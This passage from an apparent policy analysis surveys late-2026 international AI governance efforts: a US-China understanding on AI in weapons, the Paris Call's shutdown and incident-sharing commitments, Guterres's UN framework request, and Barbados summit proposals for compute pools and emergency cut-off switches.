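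This understanding concerns weapons, where Harack and colleagues think verification is least likely to work. It may hold anyway, because neither president gains much by letting a machine start a war. A limit on compute would be harder to maintain, since a leader could gain a great deal by cheating. There was little sign of such a limit at the same meeting. Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for safety cooperation (Euronews, 2026), and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Washington had tightened its chip controls earlier that week.

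The Paris Call, which France launched on 9 November, is more detailed, but neither power backs it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promise to share information about serious incidents.

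The Paris Call contains no compute cap, inspection system or penalty, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a French safety group's complaint that it lacks enforcement power. But support has grown. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* named six countries, and two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. Macron also wants countries to require companies to accept the principles before entering their markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That would give companies a reason to stay in, though it would do less to restrain a government with a decisive lead.

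At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request, urging member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

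Smaller countries at the summit were more concerned with access and control. Participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of compute. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers of AI to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Such a switch would protect a buyer from a dangerous model, but not from a supplier withdrawing a useful one.
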